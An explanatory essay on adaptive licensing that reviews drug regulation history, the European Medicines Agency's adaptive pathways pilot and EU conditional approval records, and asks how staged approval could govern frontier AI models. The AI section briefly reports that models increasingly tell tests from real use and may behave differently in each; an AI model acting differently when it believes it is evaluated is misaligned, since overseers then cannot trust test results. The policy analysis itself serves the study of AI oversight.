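# Adaptive licensing as a model for regulating frontier AI

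## Approving a product before its risks are known

Adaptive licensing is a way of regulating products whose risks are still uncertain. A regulator approves a product for limited use, requires further evidence about it, and widens, narrows or withdraws the approval as that evidence comes in. The idea took its present form in the regulation of medicines around 2012. Pesticide regulators and the managers of forests, rivers and game birds have used related approaches, some of them decades older. Adaptive licensing is relevant to artificial intelligence because developers release the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, before anyone knows much about the harm they could do.

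The usual alternative is to require evidence from the developer before a product is released. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, describes how American drug law came to work this way. In 1937 Harold Watkins, a chemist at S.E. Massengill Co., developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common drug for strep infections. The company's laboratory checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company shipped 633 crates around the country. Nobody tested it for toxicity until doctors in Oklahoma began to report deaths. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison also used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required firms to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, and in 1962 it also required clinical trials to test whether the drug worked. Under this system, called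 approval regulation, the developer must test the product, and a regulator can block its release based on the results.

A rule that makes everyone wait for proof also harms people, though they are harder to count. HIV patients and their advocates made this point to drug regulators in the 1980s. *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways* (Eichler, Baird and colleagues, 2015) argues that it applies well beyond fast-moving diseases. If roughly the same number of people fall ill each year, each year of delay excludes one year's worth of patients, those who have just passed the point at which treatment could help. This holds for both a cancer that kills within months and a joint disease that does its damage over a decade. The argument assumes that the drug works, which the regulator is still waiting to find out. A presentation at the National Academies, which quoted an old joke that the FDA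 approves drugs either too fast or too slowly, called this "the regulator's dilemma".

Waiting may not produce the missing knowledge, because some of it can come only from approval or something like it. Trials often leave out patients over 60 and those with other illnesses, as The Medicine Maker's *Adapting to the Future of Licensing* points out, so a drug's effects on these patients show up only once doctors start prescribing it. Trials can also miss rare harms. If a drug injures one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a one in four chance of including at least one such injury.

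### One decision or several

Conventional licensing deals with the dilemma through a single yes-or-no decision. *Adaptive licensing* (2012), the paper that set out the newer approach, objects that this treats an experimental therapy as fully vetted from the moment it is approved. Approval increases the number of people exposed to the therapy but adds no evidence about it.

The 2012 definition, which Eichler and colleagues repeat, calls adaptive licensing "a prospectively planned, flexible approach to regulation of drugs and biologics". "Prospectively planned" matters most here. Any regulator may pull a drug after a scandal. Under adaptive licensing the regulator and the developer agree beforehand what they do not know, how they will find out, and what may happen to the licence when they do. Such a regime needs five parts:

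1. An entry standard. The expected benefits must already outweigh the expected risks for the people who will get the product. What the regulator relaxes is the certainty it demands, from clear and convincing evidence to something nearer the balance of probabilities.
2. Limited exposure. The first licence covers a defined group, typically patients with a serious condition and no good treatment, and the regulator tries to discourage use outside it.
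3. A duty to produce evidence. The developer commits itself to particular studies by particular dates.
4. Scheduled review. The regulator looks at the licence again at points fixed in the plan, whether or not anything has gone visibly wrong.
5. Power to widen, narrow or withdraw the approval. The plan may include a withdrawal trigger, a finding named in advance that obliges the regulator or the developer to restrict or end use.

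When adaptive licensing was proposed, drug law already had a simpler version, called conditional approval. It lets a developer market a product on incomplete evidence, provided the developer supplies the missing evidence later. The European Union's conditional marketing authorisation and the United States' accelerated approval both work this way. The early evidence often concerns a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as survival. A confirmatory study must then test whether the product improves that outcome. Conditional approval sets an entry standard and requires further evidence, but it need not begin with limited use or plan any stages beyond the confirmatory study.

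In 2015, Eichler and colleagues predicted that full adaptive licensing would expose patients to lower actual risks than conventional licensing, despite less evidence at first approval, because use would be narrower and monitoring tighter. The group included regulators, several drug company employees and other people with a stake in the answer, but they reported others' doubts fairly. Bodies that assess the value of medicines for health systems feared losing tried and tested routes to market, and some critics thought the existing rules were flexible enough. The European Medicines Agency tested the idea in a pilot from 2014 to 2016.

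The design's weak point is that approval weakens the developer's incentive to finish its studies. Before approval, the developer needs the regulator's consent. Afterwards, its product is already on sale, and the outstanding study can only confirm the approval or lead to its withdrawal. The design then depends on the last three parts of the list.

### Risks with numbers and risks without

"Uncertain" covers two quite different situations, and staged approval suits one of them much better than the other.

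The HIV drug abacavir causes a dangerous hypersensitivity reaction in some patients. Doctors knew what the reaction was and could count how often it happened, and researchers then found a genetic marker that identifies the patients at high risk. Prescribers now screen those patients out, and most of the others can take the drug safely. This kind of risk is measurable, meaning that one can list the possible outcomes and attach a probability to each. More patients and better records make the estimate more precise, and regulators can adjust the licence as it changes.

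Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of industrial chemicals, were inert under ordinary conditions and less hazardous in the familiar ways than the substances they replaced. In 1974, scientists proposed a mechanism by which CFCs could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Before then, hardly anyone could have estimated the probability of that harm, because nobody had identified it as a possibility. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a review of hazards that regulators recognised late, classifies the case as "ignorance". It separates this from "uncertainty", where people can name the outcomes but have no basis for assigning probabilities. Here, "deep uncertainty" covers both the case where nobody can assign the probabilities and the case where nobody can even list the possible harms. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses the term more broadly, to include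 disputes over how to value the outcomes.

A duty to produce evidence would have done little about CFCs. Manufacturers could have run toxicity studies for decades and truthfully reported no problems. Researchers discovered the Antarctic ozone loss while doing work for another purpose. Britain's handling of BSE, or mad cow disease, was a similar but less excusable failure. For years, officials cited the absence of evidence of harm while nobody was carrying out the studies that could have found it.

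The European Environment Agency advises asking how reversible a step is when its risks are unknown. Even without any idea of what CFCs might do, regulators could have known that they were new, long-lasting and would spread everywhere, so any harm would be slow to go away. Limited exposure and a power of withdrawal are useful against unknown harms, but only where withdrawal actually removes the product from the world.

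### When the manager runs the experiment

People who manage wildlife, forests and rivers have their own method for acting under uncertainty, called adaptive management since the late 1970s. They design their programmes so that their actions test rival hypotheses, and they use the results in later decisions. Williams and Brown (2012), in *Adaptive Management*, a guide for the US Department of the Interior, describe this as learning by doing, with the manager's own interventions as the experimental treatments.

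Suppose a fish stock is shrinking, and biologists disagree about whether fishing or poor spawning habitat is to blame. The manager has each side write its view down as a model, lowers the catch limit, and records what each model predicts for next year's stock. A survey then shows which prediction was closer, and the manager gives that model more weight when setting the next limit. A manager who used trial and error, without these predictions, would learn that a measure had failed but not much about why.

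Williams and Brown set fairly demanding conditions for using the method. The decision must be one that cannot wait, the objectives must be clear enough to measure, and monitoring must be able to reduce the uncertainty. The manager must also be free to act on the results, and the people involved must stay committed for years. They warn that when there are too many unknowns, learning may become too slow to justify the cost. In their 2013 journal article *Adaptive Management*, they concede that forty years of application had produced relatively few successes. The reasons they list include managers who see admitting uncertainty as admitting incompetence, and agencies that stop paying for monitoring after the initial enthusiasm fades.

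Adaptive management resembles adaptive licensing on paper, but the important difference is who runs the experiment. A fisheries manager sets the catch limit, can commission the survey, and loses no sales if the favoured hypothesis is false. A licensing regulator usually neither makes the product nor studies it. It depends on the developer to design the test, pay for it, finish it and hand over the results, and a bad result costs the developer money. When adaptive management fails, the likely causes are therefore budgets, politics and timidity. Adaptive licensing can fail for all those reasons and also because the developer would rather not produce the evidence.

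### Frontier models and how they reach users

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) limits the term to highly capable models that *could* have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" was deliberate, because the paper's proposed precautions would have to start before anyone knew whether a given model was dangerous. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. Under either definition, a model that belongs to the category this year may not belong to it next year.

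Most people use these models through hosted access, meaning that the model runs on computers the developer controls. Users reach it through a chat page or an interface that lets other software send it requests. The developer can monitor its use, change its safeguards, or revoke a user's access. The developer can also start with a few vetted users and gradually widen access. This practice, called staged release, is much like the limited exposure under a first drug licence.

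Other developers publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. This helps researchers and smaller firms. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can recall published weights, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and much of the use goes unmonitored. A regulator could revoke permission to distribute such a model but could not get the copies back, which makes published weights more like CFCs than abacavir in this respect.

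Leading companies internally use models that are more capable than any they offer the public, and outsiders see very little of this. A regime that licenses sale to the public, as drug law largely does, would not cover this internal use. *Certified Safe* puts unsanctioned deployment, including internal deployment, first among the difficulties facing an approval regime for AI.

The risks of a frontier model remain unclear at first deployment, even after testing, partly because of how developers make it. They train the model on enormous quantities of data rather than writing its abilities line by line, then test it to find out what it has learned to do. They often cannot explain why it produces a particular output. The tests are also an unreliable guide to what happens in use, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". A general-purpose model has more uses than any tester can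 list, and some harms do not show up in benchmark scores. In one study Bengio and colleagues cite, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often, with similar benchmark results. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and may behave differently in each.

A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but an AI model keeps gaining tools, permissions and surrounding software, any of which can change what it is able to do. The developer holds most of the relevant information and has commercial reasons to keep some of it private. Bengio and colleagues say this leaves governments with an "evidence dilemma", in which they can act early and risk locking in a bad rule, or wait and leave people exposed. Drug regulators face the same dilemma, but AI involves more deep uncertainty.

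The World Internet Conference recommends responding promptly to harms that occur often and spread quickly, and containing them. For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance, and having the means to roll the model back or shut it down. This seems right, and it limits the adaptive approach. A regulator can learn about frequent, small harms by watching them happen, but it cannot take that approach to catastrophes.

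### Four questions for each case

Medicines, pesticides, ducks and rivers have little in common with one another or with AI, but their regulatory regimes can be compared by whether the adaptive part of each one worked. Four questions help to judge this.

1. Did the evidence arrive? A developer may start the promised study late, fail to recruit enough participants, or never finish.
2. Was it informative? A study can arrive on time and settle nothing, because it was too small, measured a surrogate endpoint once again, or looked for the wrong harm.
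3. Did the decision change? Clear evidence does nothing by itself if the regulator lacks the power to act on it, or has the power and hesitates. Where the evidence supported the original decision, leaving it alone was the correct response, and the question becomes whether a different result would have moved anyone.
4. How long did that take? The clock runs from first approval to the revised decision, and people remain exposed, or go without, for all of it. A delay of several years is bad enough with a drug, which will at least be the same drug at the end. The best AI systems improve from month to month, so an answer that took as long might concern a model that hardly anyone still used.

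## The European Medicines Agency's adaptive pathways pilot

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new drugs for the European Union. In March 2014 it began testing adaptive licensing, which it later renamed adaptive pathways, on drugs still in development. Its senior medical officer, Hans-Georg Eichler, was the lead author of the 2012 paper that proposed the idea. By the time the pilot ended in 2016, academics, drug bulletins and health insurers were disputing whether the agency should go further.

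### What Eichler and colleagues wanted to change

Eichler's main complaint about conventional licensing was that it wastes the experience of patients who take a drug after approval. In slides for a talk in March 2012, also titled *Adaptive licensing*, he called approval "the magic moment". Under adaptive licensing, the number of patients taking a drug would grow more slowly after approval, and the regulator would use their records in its next decision.

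The slides also gave an economic reason. The number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion dollars of industry research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved roughly every nine years. A company that must prove its drug in a huge trial before selling it risks a large amount of money at once. If it could start with a small group of patients, it could spread that risk over several stages.

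By 2015, Eichler and colleagues were putting more weight on a scientific reason, which seems the strongest of the three. Doctors now divide many diseases into subtypes that respond differently to treatment. Ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, acts on the product of a gene with more than 1,900 known mutations, only a few of which are common enough for a randomised trial. The European plan for ivacaftor therefore combined conventional trials for some patient groups with uncontrolled case series for others. For the rarest mutations, useful evidence might come only after years of ordinary use.

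The 2012 proposal also called for the company, the regulators and the payers to agree in advance on a "comprehensive development and licensing plan" (quoted in Fierlbeck and Herder, 2015, *Evidence and Policy in Pharmaceutical Regulation*). Payers are the insurers and national health services that buy most medicines. They take advice from health technology assessment (HTA) bodies, such as Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which judge whether a drug is worth its price. Regulators ask whether a drug does more good than harm, but HTA bodies usually ask whether it does more good than the existing treatment, which may take a different trial to answer. A company can therefore win approval for a drug that payers then refuse to buy.

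Eichler's slides included a list of obstacles. People might think the agency had lowered its standards, companies might not commit to the later studies, and prescriptions might be hard to keep within the narrow licence. He also worried about "loss of equipoise". A randomised trial needs patients and doctors who are unsure which treatment is better. Once a drug is on sale, many will have made up their minds, and few will agree to random assignment.

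### How the pilot worked

The agency gained no new powers for the pilot. EMA's *Adaptive pathways*, a statement that accompanied the final report, described the approach as a way of using existing tools. The main one was conditional marketing authorisation, available since 2006. A 2012 law had also strengthened the monitoring of drugs on sale. The company would agree a plan for further studies before approval and be legally bound by it afterwards. Some supporters of adaptive licensing had wanted a more ambitious version, with new legislation.

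The main change under adaptive pathways was meant to be earlier discussion between the agency and companies, while the companies could still change their trials. EMA's *Adaptive Pathways Workshop* records a December 2016 meeting at which Tomas Salmonson, who chaired the EMA committee that assesses medicines, said that many companies had asked for conditional authorisation late, when the agency's assessment had already made clear that they would not get a standard one. Companies in that position were trying to rescue an application and had not planned to gather evidence in stages.

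*EMA to Continue Adaptive Pathways Program as Pilot Ends* (Brennan, 2016) lists three things a proposal had to contain. The first was approval in stages. A company could start with the patients in greatest need and seek a wider licence as evidence accumulated. Alternatively, it could obtain a conditional authorisation based on a surrogate endpoint or early results from a small sample, then reduce the uncertainty with further data.

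The second was a plan for using "real-world data", the agency's term for data collected outside randomised trials. Such data come from patient registries, electronic health records and insurance claims. They cover elderly people and people with several illnesses, whom trials tend to leave out. But doctors and patients, rather than chance, decide who takes the drug. If healthier patients tend to choose it, the drug will look better than it is.

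The third was the early involvement of HTA bodies and others whose decisions affect access, including patients. The company had to say how it would meet their demands as well as the regulator's.

An application went through up to four steps:

1. The company sent the agency a proposal for a drug in development, and the agency screened it.
2. If the proposal looked suitable, the company had a short "Stage I" meeting with regulators to improve the design.
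3. At a longer "Stage II" meeting, HTA bodies and sometimes patients joined the discussion. These talks were confidential and committed nobody, so that a company could float an idea without being held to it.
4. The company then sought formal scientific advice on its detailed plans, either from the EMA alone or from the EMA and HTA bodies in parallel.

A company that completed the pilot came out with a better plan, but not a licence. The last step was scientific advice, which is not legally binding and does not guarantee authorisation, as Nicotera, Sferrazza and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Iterative Development of Medicines Through the European Medicine Agency's Adaptive Pathway Approach*.

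### From 62 applications to seven

The agency received 62 applications, about a third of them for cancer drugs. It took 20 to Stage I and 18 to Stage II. Seven went on to formal advice, six of them with the EMA and health technology assessment (HTA) bodies in parallel and one with the EMA alone. Of those six, two were for cancer, two for blood disorders, one for infections and one for heart disease. The agency advised most of the other companies to develop their drugs in the traditional way.

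*Adaptive pathways*, a summary from the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO), gives the reasons for rejection. Some programmes had no scope for staged expansion, and some concerned conditions that already had adequate treatments. Others were too far advanced for the plan to change, which Nicotera and colleagues single out as a common factor in the refusals. They add that some companies proposed drugs that were already midway through the normal process or at high risk of failing it. This practice, which Salmonson wanted to end, encouraged the suspicion that adaptive pathways was a last resort for weak products.

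Some proposals stalled even after acceptance because expert advice on the detailed protocols cast doubt on whether the studies were feasible and sound. According to the final report, as quoted in Fierce Biotech's *EMA keeps adaptive approval pathway open after 2-year pilot project*, regulators and companies could agree on a staged plan only if there was a reliable surrogate endpoint, a clearly identifiable first group of patients, and trust that the company could collect long-term data after approval.

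A reliable surrogate endpoint means that researchers already understand the disease fairly well, and a clear first group of patients means that they know who stands to benefit. They are mostly uncertain about how large the benefit is and how long it lasts, which they can learn by following more patients for longer. The pilot therefore favoured drugs with measurable risks, and it offers little guidance on deep uncertainty.

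All 18 Stage II proposals included a plan for real-world data, but these plans were the weakest part. Companies suggested using disease registries to learn how patients fare without the drug, comparing treated patients with those in the registries, and collecting results from patients who received the drug on compassionate grounds before approval. The agency concluded that most of the plans were vague about the purpose of the data, lacked the practical detail needed to judge how far the data could confirm that a drug worked, and did not critically discuss bias.

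Participation was patchy too. Patient representatives attended four of the 18 Stage II meetings. Nine national bodies involved in assessing or paying for medicines took part, but the agency admitted that the work had burdened them and its own staff. Most companies offered little on how they would demonstrate value or obtain reimbursement, although addressing these questions was one of the project's purposes.

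The pilot ended before the EU had authorised any of its drugs. It tested whether companies, regulators and HTA bodies could plan a staged approval together, and occasionally they could. Learning whether staged approval improves health would have required following patients who took the drugs and comparing them with similar patients under conventional licensing. The agency counted the pilot a success because it had brought the parties together to agree on plans. That is a reasonable result for a first attempt, but discussing future studies is the easier part of adaptive licensing. Eichler and colleagues' prediction that patients would run lower actual risks remained untested.

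### Did the agency lower its standards?

In May 2016 nine academics wrote to the agency about the pilot. They thanked it for an idea of "great potential benefit for society" but challenged most of the idea's assumptions. The European Public Health Alliance (EPHA) published the letter with its *Scientists voice concerns about adaptive pathways*. Eichler and Guido Rasi, the agency's executive director, answered point by point on 16 June in EMA's *Adaptive pathways* (2016). Four of the nine were unpersuaded and joined Davis, Lexchin and colleagues (2016) in writing *"Adaptive pathways" to drug authorisation* for the BMJ, a medical journal. The paper, published two weeks after the final report, disputed several of the agency's replies.

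Davis and colleagues' central objection was that early evidence is a poor guide. Nearly half of the drugs that succeed in medium-sized phase II trials fail in the large confirmatory trials of phase III, mostly because they do not work or are not safe. They argued that a drug approved after phase II would have about an even chance of being unsafe, ineffective or both.

The agency had already replied that it would hold these drugs to the same benefit-risk standard as any other. It also said it aimed to "pick the winners" and had rejected most applicants for that reason.

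Some of this dispute comes from two meanings of "standard". The agency could require the same balance of benefit and risk while being less certain that it had judged that balance correctly. Eichler and colleagues had said in 2015 that they would accept less certainty at first approval, so the assurance that nothing would change was true only of the required balance. Davis and colleagues' even odds are also too simple, because they describe all drugs that finish phase II, and the agency meant to approve only the promising ones. But it had no record of picking those drugs successfully, and a regulator that could reliably identify them after phase II would have much less need of phase III.

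It was also unclear how many drugs the agency meant adaptive pathways to cover. Rasi and Eichler told the academics that it was for patients with an unmet medical need, not for all medicines. But the 2015 paper, which both men co-wrote, had predicted that it would become necessary for most new drugs. In *Payers' Views of the Changes Arising through the Possible Adoption of Adaptive Pathways*, Ermisch, Bucsics and colleagues (2016) pointed out that the 2015 paper's argument about the cost of delay could open adaptive pathways to all new medicines. Stefan Lange, deputy director of Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), told Reuters that early approval on reduced data might "become the norm", as Fierce Biotech reported in *National agency pushback against EMA fast track continues*.

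### Could ordinary care supply the missing evidence?

Adaptive licensing depends on better evidence arriving after approval, and the critics doubted that real-world data could provide it. Davis and colleagues gave the example of hormone replacement therapy. Observational studies, which record what happens to patients without assigning treatments, had suggested that it protected women against dementia and heart attacks, but randomised trials overturned both findings. They noted that the bias in observational studies is on average larger than the effect being studied.

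More data may not settle whether a drug is safe. The EMA approved pioglitazone, a diabetes drug, in 2000, and early studies suggested that it might cause bladder cancer. More than a dozen observational studies then reached conflicting conclusions. By 2016 the question was still open, and the drug was off patent but remained on sale in many European countries.

The agency answered that randomised trials had also produced misleading results, and that it wanted observational data to supplement trials, not replace them. It said experts would help plan the data collection and repeated reviews would correct mistakes quickly. At the December workshop, its staff cited eculizumab, a drug for a rare blood disease. In 2015 the agency had extended the drug's use to patients who had never needed a transfusion. It relied on registry data because it thought a trial with an untreated group would be inappropriate.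 Real-world safety data had also contributed to around 20% of recent drug withdrawals in the EU.

These examples show that real-world data can reveal some harms, and can occasionally support a wider licence when doctors already know that the drug works. They do not show that such data can establish whether a drug works when that is in doubt. Beate Wieseler of IQWiG told the workshop that she could not see how inherently uncertain data would resolve uncertainty about a treatment's effect.

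IQWiG had made the same complaint in August, in a statement that Medical Xpress reprinted as *Adaptive pathways* (2016). It said that neither the industry nor the EMA had a concept for drawing reliable conclusions from real-world data, and that the agency should pause and rethink before considering more drugs. The agency rejected IQWiG's conclusions and said the pilot was "intended to be a learning exercise" about such data, according to BioCentury's *EMA responds to IQWiG criticism of adaptive pathway* (2016). It also refused to stop taking applications, as Pink Sheet reported in *EMA Defends Adaptive Pathways Against Fresh Attack Following Pilot Report*. IQWiG had the better case on the substance, because its main evidence was the agency's own verdict on the companies' plans, and the agency had published no method to replace them.

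Workshop participants heard about one promising solution, the Salford Lung Study. Researchers in and around the English city of Salford randomly assigned patients with chronic lung disease to treatments, then followed them unobtrusively through their normal medical care. This design kept randomisation, the main strength of a trial, while showing how the drug performed in ordinary patients. Davis and colleagues also favoured trials of this type. Some participants warned that the study would be difficult to repeat routinely and did not strictly fit adaptive pathways.

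### Would restrictions and withdrawals hold?

A narrow first licence protects people only if doctors respect it. Davis and colleagues doubted that they would, especially when a drug's makers promote it as a breakthrough. Doctors had kept prescribing ordinary drugs outside their licences despite repeated warnings, and had been slow to give up treatments that large trials had discredited. Francesca Cattarin of the European consumer organisation BEUC told the workshop that, according to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, doctors prescribe a third of medicines incorrectly.

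Rasi and Eichler conceded that past experience had been disappointing. They argued that restrictions could work if regulators planned them in advance, and cited two recent examples. Davis and colleagues replied that both examples relied on fairly small surveys.

On withdrawal, the agency pointed to the 2012 law, which had given it better monitoring and binding plans for managing each new drug's risks. It also rejected the charge that companies fail to complete the studies they promise, although the record of conditional authorisations was already concerning. Davis and colleagues acknowledged that the agency had become more active since 2012, but argued that regulators who left harmful drugs on sale usually had the power to act and were too tolerant of harm to use it. If they are right, stronger legal powers address the wrong problem. Eichler and colleagues had themselves written in 2015 that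 removing a drug from the market can be politically difficult.

### Who carries the cost of being wrong?

If a drug does not work, patients have suffered its side effects for nothing, and payers have lost money they could have spent on something else. Ermisch and colleagues, many of whom worked for European health insurers and health services, wanted to know who would pay to collect data from thousands of patients after approval. They also wanted exit terms agreed in advance, such as price cuts, rebates or an end to reimbursement if the benefit did not appear. Such contracts existed, but Bouvy, Sapede and Garner found in *Managed Entry Agreements for Pharmaceuticals in the Context of Adaptive Pathways in Europe* (2018) that payers did not commonly tie payment to results for drugs with conditional authorisations between 2006 and 2016.

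Early approval can also hurt companies. In Germany, patients have access to every authorised drug, but the price depends on how much the drug adds to existing treatment. Van Lente (2016), of the German insurer federation AOK, explained in *Adaptive Pathways Workshop* that when the evidence is thin, assessors may find no added benefit, and the company then has to negotiate from the price of the older drug.

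The agency replied to the payers mainly by offering to involve them earlier, which helps with planning but does not bind them. The academics had asked for a plan for later evidence that would be legally binding on all parties. In the agency's June letter, Rasi and Eichler agreed with the aim but noted that EU law could bind only the company holding the authorisation. Payers could therefore abandon the plan, and so could the hospitals whose records it depended on.

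The public could not check any of these plans. In a joint statement that Prescrire published as *EMA's report on adaptive pathways* (2016), the Nordic Cochrane Centre, the Medicines in Europe Forum and the International Society of Drug Bulletins complained that the final report withheld the drugs' intended uses, the trial data companies would submit and the names of the patient groups consulted. They called the pilot a failure, and said that if commercial secrecy prevented proper reporting it was "doubly a failure". The agency said in both the report and the June letter that companies would not discuss early plans frankly without confidentiality, and that it would publish the documents on any drug the EU later authorised. This is a fair reason to protect a company's trade secrets but a poor one to withhold the methods, since a pilot is meant to let others judge whether its methods work.

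### What became of the idea and the drugs

The agency kept adaptive pathways but stopped treating it as a separate project. From August 2016 it handled new proposals through its existing system of parallel advice with HTA bodies, adding one preliminary meeting for most companies and two for small ones. In the same year it launched PRIME, a scheme that gives early advice and faster assessment to promising drugs for unmet needs. PRIME kept the early dialogue of adaptive pathways but did not require approval in stages. In 2019, Nicotera and colleagues, who favoured adaptive pathways, still described it as a concept in development.

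Work on real-world data continued separately from the pilot. Citeline's *EMA Advances Use Of Real-World Data By HTAs And Payers* reports that EU regulators were commissioning their own studies in 2023 and early 2024, and that HTA bodies and payers had begun to use the same network. This work may prove more useful than the pilot, because a regulator that commissions a study does not have to wait for the developer to finish one.

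The agency did not name the drugs it had selected, but at least four companies announced that they were taking part, including Immunocore, Pluristem and F2G. Immunocore's drug for a rare melanoma of the eye won EU approval in 2022, after a randomised trial showed that patients who took it lived longer. Pluristem was testing a cell therapy for blocked leg arteries in a large trial, but abandoned the trial when an interim analysis suggested that it would fail. The FDA declined to approve F2G's antifungal drug in 2023.

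The fourth was bluebird bio, with a gene therapy for beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. The therapy was called LentiGlobin BB305 during the pilot and was later sold as Zynteglo. It came closest to the course Eichler had imagined. In 2019 the EU gave it a conditional authorisation for a narrow group, patients aged 12 and over with certain forms of the disease who needed regular transfusions and had no matched related donor for a transplant. The company asked for nearly €1.6 million per patient in five yearly instalments, and payers would owe the last four only if the treatment kept working.

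German payers and bluebird could not agree on a price, and the company withdrew Zynteglo from Germany in 2021. Earlier that year it had suspended sales after a patient in a trial of a related therapy developed leukaemia. The EMA investigated, found no evidence that Zynteglo causes blood cancer, and kept the authorisation in place. By then bluebird was leaving Europe because it did not expect to get the prices it wanted there. The authorisation ended in 2022 at the company's request, before the regulator had widened it to a larger group of patients.

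## Conditional approval of medicines in the European Union

The adaptive pathways pilot relied mainly on an existing procedure, conditional marketing authorisation. The EU has used this procedure to approve dozens of medicines since 2006, and has had to decide what to do when studies still missing at approval were late, had negative results, or were never submitted.

### The rules

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006) covers drugs for life-threatening or seriously debilitating diseases, drugs for rare diseases, and products for public health emergencies. The European Medicines Agency's medicines committee may recommend a conditional authorisation if a product meets four criteria:

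1. Its benefits outweigh its risks on the evidence available.
2. The company will probably be able to supply comprehensive clinical data later.
3. The product fills an unmet medical need. Either no satisfactory treatment exists, or the new one offers a major advantage over it.
4. The benefit to public health of having the product now outweighs the risk of not yet having all the data.

The committee only gives an opinion, and the European Commission makes the binding decision. Outside emergencies, only the clinical data may be incomplete.

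The second criterion requires regulators to judge whether the company is likely to be able to provide comprehensive data after approval. Difficulty recruiting trial patients once a drug is on sale, which Eichler foresaw, can contribute to that judgment being wrong.

Each authorisation comes with "specific obligations", which are studies that the company must start or finish by set deadlines. The agency publishes the list. The company must also tell patients in the package leaflet that the approval is conditional, and submit safety reports at least every six months.

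The authorisation lasts one year. To renew it, the company must apply at least six months before it expires and report on the progress of its studies. The committee then has 90 days to judge whether the benefits still outweigh the risks and whether to change the studies or their deadlines. If the company has applied on time, the authorisation stays valid until the Commission decides, even if the renewal is slow or disputed, because under the regulation products should not leave the market "except for reasons related to public health".

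If a company meets its obligations, the committee can recommend replacing its conditional authorisation with a standard one, which needs no annual renewal. If the evidence is disappointing, the Commission can refuse to renew the conditional authorisation, or revoke it after a special review without waiting for the renewal date. The company can also give it up. But the regulation does not specify any result that must end an authorisation, so a company does not automatically lose its authorisation if its confirmatory study fails.

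### The first ten years

The European Medicines Agency's *Conditional marketing authorisation*, a review of the scheme's first decade, counted 30 conditional authorisations up to June 2016. The EU had converted 11 of them to standard authorisations, and 17 were still conditional. Companies had withdrawn the other two, both for pandemic flu vaccines, for commercial reasons. The Commission had not revoked or suspended any of the 30. Conversion took four years on average, but less than six months for the cancer drug Sutent and just over seven years for the bowel cancer drug Vectibix.

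Companies asked for conditional approval at the outset in only 14 of the 30 cases. In the other 16, it came up during the assessment or on appeal, which fits Salmonson's complaint that companies used it to rescue applications that were in trouble.

Companies delivered the promised evidence for 57 obligations, 20 of them more than a month early and only four more than a month late. The committee had extended the deadlines for 17 of the 57, however, and counted a study as on time if it met the new deadline. Including unfinished obligations, 24 of 83 had received extensions, 11 of them for more than a year. *Postauthorization Changes to Specific Obligations of Conditionally Authorized Medicines* (2019) examined 26 medicines from the same decade and found changes to 27 of their 69 obligations.

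Some of these changes were harmless. One study of Tyverb, a breast cancer drug, was meant to measure how often the cancer spread to the brain, but it stopped early because this happened less often than expected.

Other changes were the kind that critics of early approval had feared. The lymphoma drug Adcetris got a five-year extension because its study recruited slowly. The committee's reasons included the rarity of the disease and the difficulty of finding patients "in the context of an already registered indication", meaning that the drug was already on sale for the same use. For Diacomit, an epilepsy drug, the committee accepted observational data in place of a randomised, placebo-controlled trial, partly because the consortium running the trial had broken up. It also let the maker of the HIV drug Intelence replace a slow-recruiting study with a review of existing patient records. Both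 drugs went on to receive standard authorisation with weaker evidence than the committee had first demanded. The agency classed only the changes for Diacomit, Intelence and Tyverb as major.

Half of the 77 studies that the committee required measured a different outcome from the trials behind the first approval, often safety or survival. More than a third measured the same outcome or a closely related one. Most followed patients for longer, which is useful, but longer follow-up of a surrogate endpoint still doesn't measure the benefit to patients directly.

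Eight of the 11 converted products gained new or broader uses while they were still conditional, and the required studies supported the change for four of them. The HIV drug Prezista followed a path very close to the one Eichler described. It was first licensed for heavily treated patients for whom several drug combinations had failed, and its licence later expanded to treated adults more generally.

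The agency reported that later evidence had confirmed that the benefits outweighed the risks for every conditional product whose studies were complete. But only 11 products had converted to standard authorisation and none had failed, so the first decade could not show whether the EU would act on unfavourable evidence.

### Later studies and the question of benefit

The EU has come to use conditional approval more often. It granted 47 conditional authorisations from 2017 to 2022, 26 of them for cancer drugs. Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*, followed those 26 to the end of March 2025. Ten had converted to standard authorisations, two had been withdrawn from the market, and 14 were still conditional. The median time to conversion or withdrawal was about four and a half years.

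Much of that wait was planned from the start. Nine of the 26 drugs had a final deadline more than five years after approval. Of the 14 that were still conditional, only four had passed their final deadline, and the other ten had studies that were not yet due. Pressing companies to finish on time would not have helped much with those ten.

The evidence at approval was limited. Of the 28 main trials, 26 had no comparison group, and all of them used surrogate endpoints, usually the share of patients whose tumours shrank. The median trial assessed about 100 people.

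Independent researchers have judged companies' punctuality less favourably than the agency did. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* examined the status, as of December 2018, of cancer drugs that the EU had approved between 2009 and 2013. Half of the approvals with outstanding clinical studies had completed them all, but only one had done so entirely on time. The other half were all behind schedule. These figures include drugs with standard approval, which had a median delay of 29 months, compared with six months for those with conditional approval. The annual renewal of conditional approvals may partly explain the difference, because it makes companies account for their progress every year.

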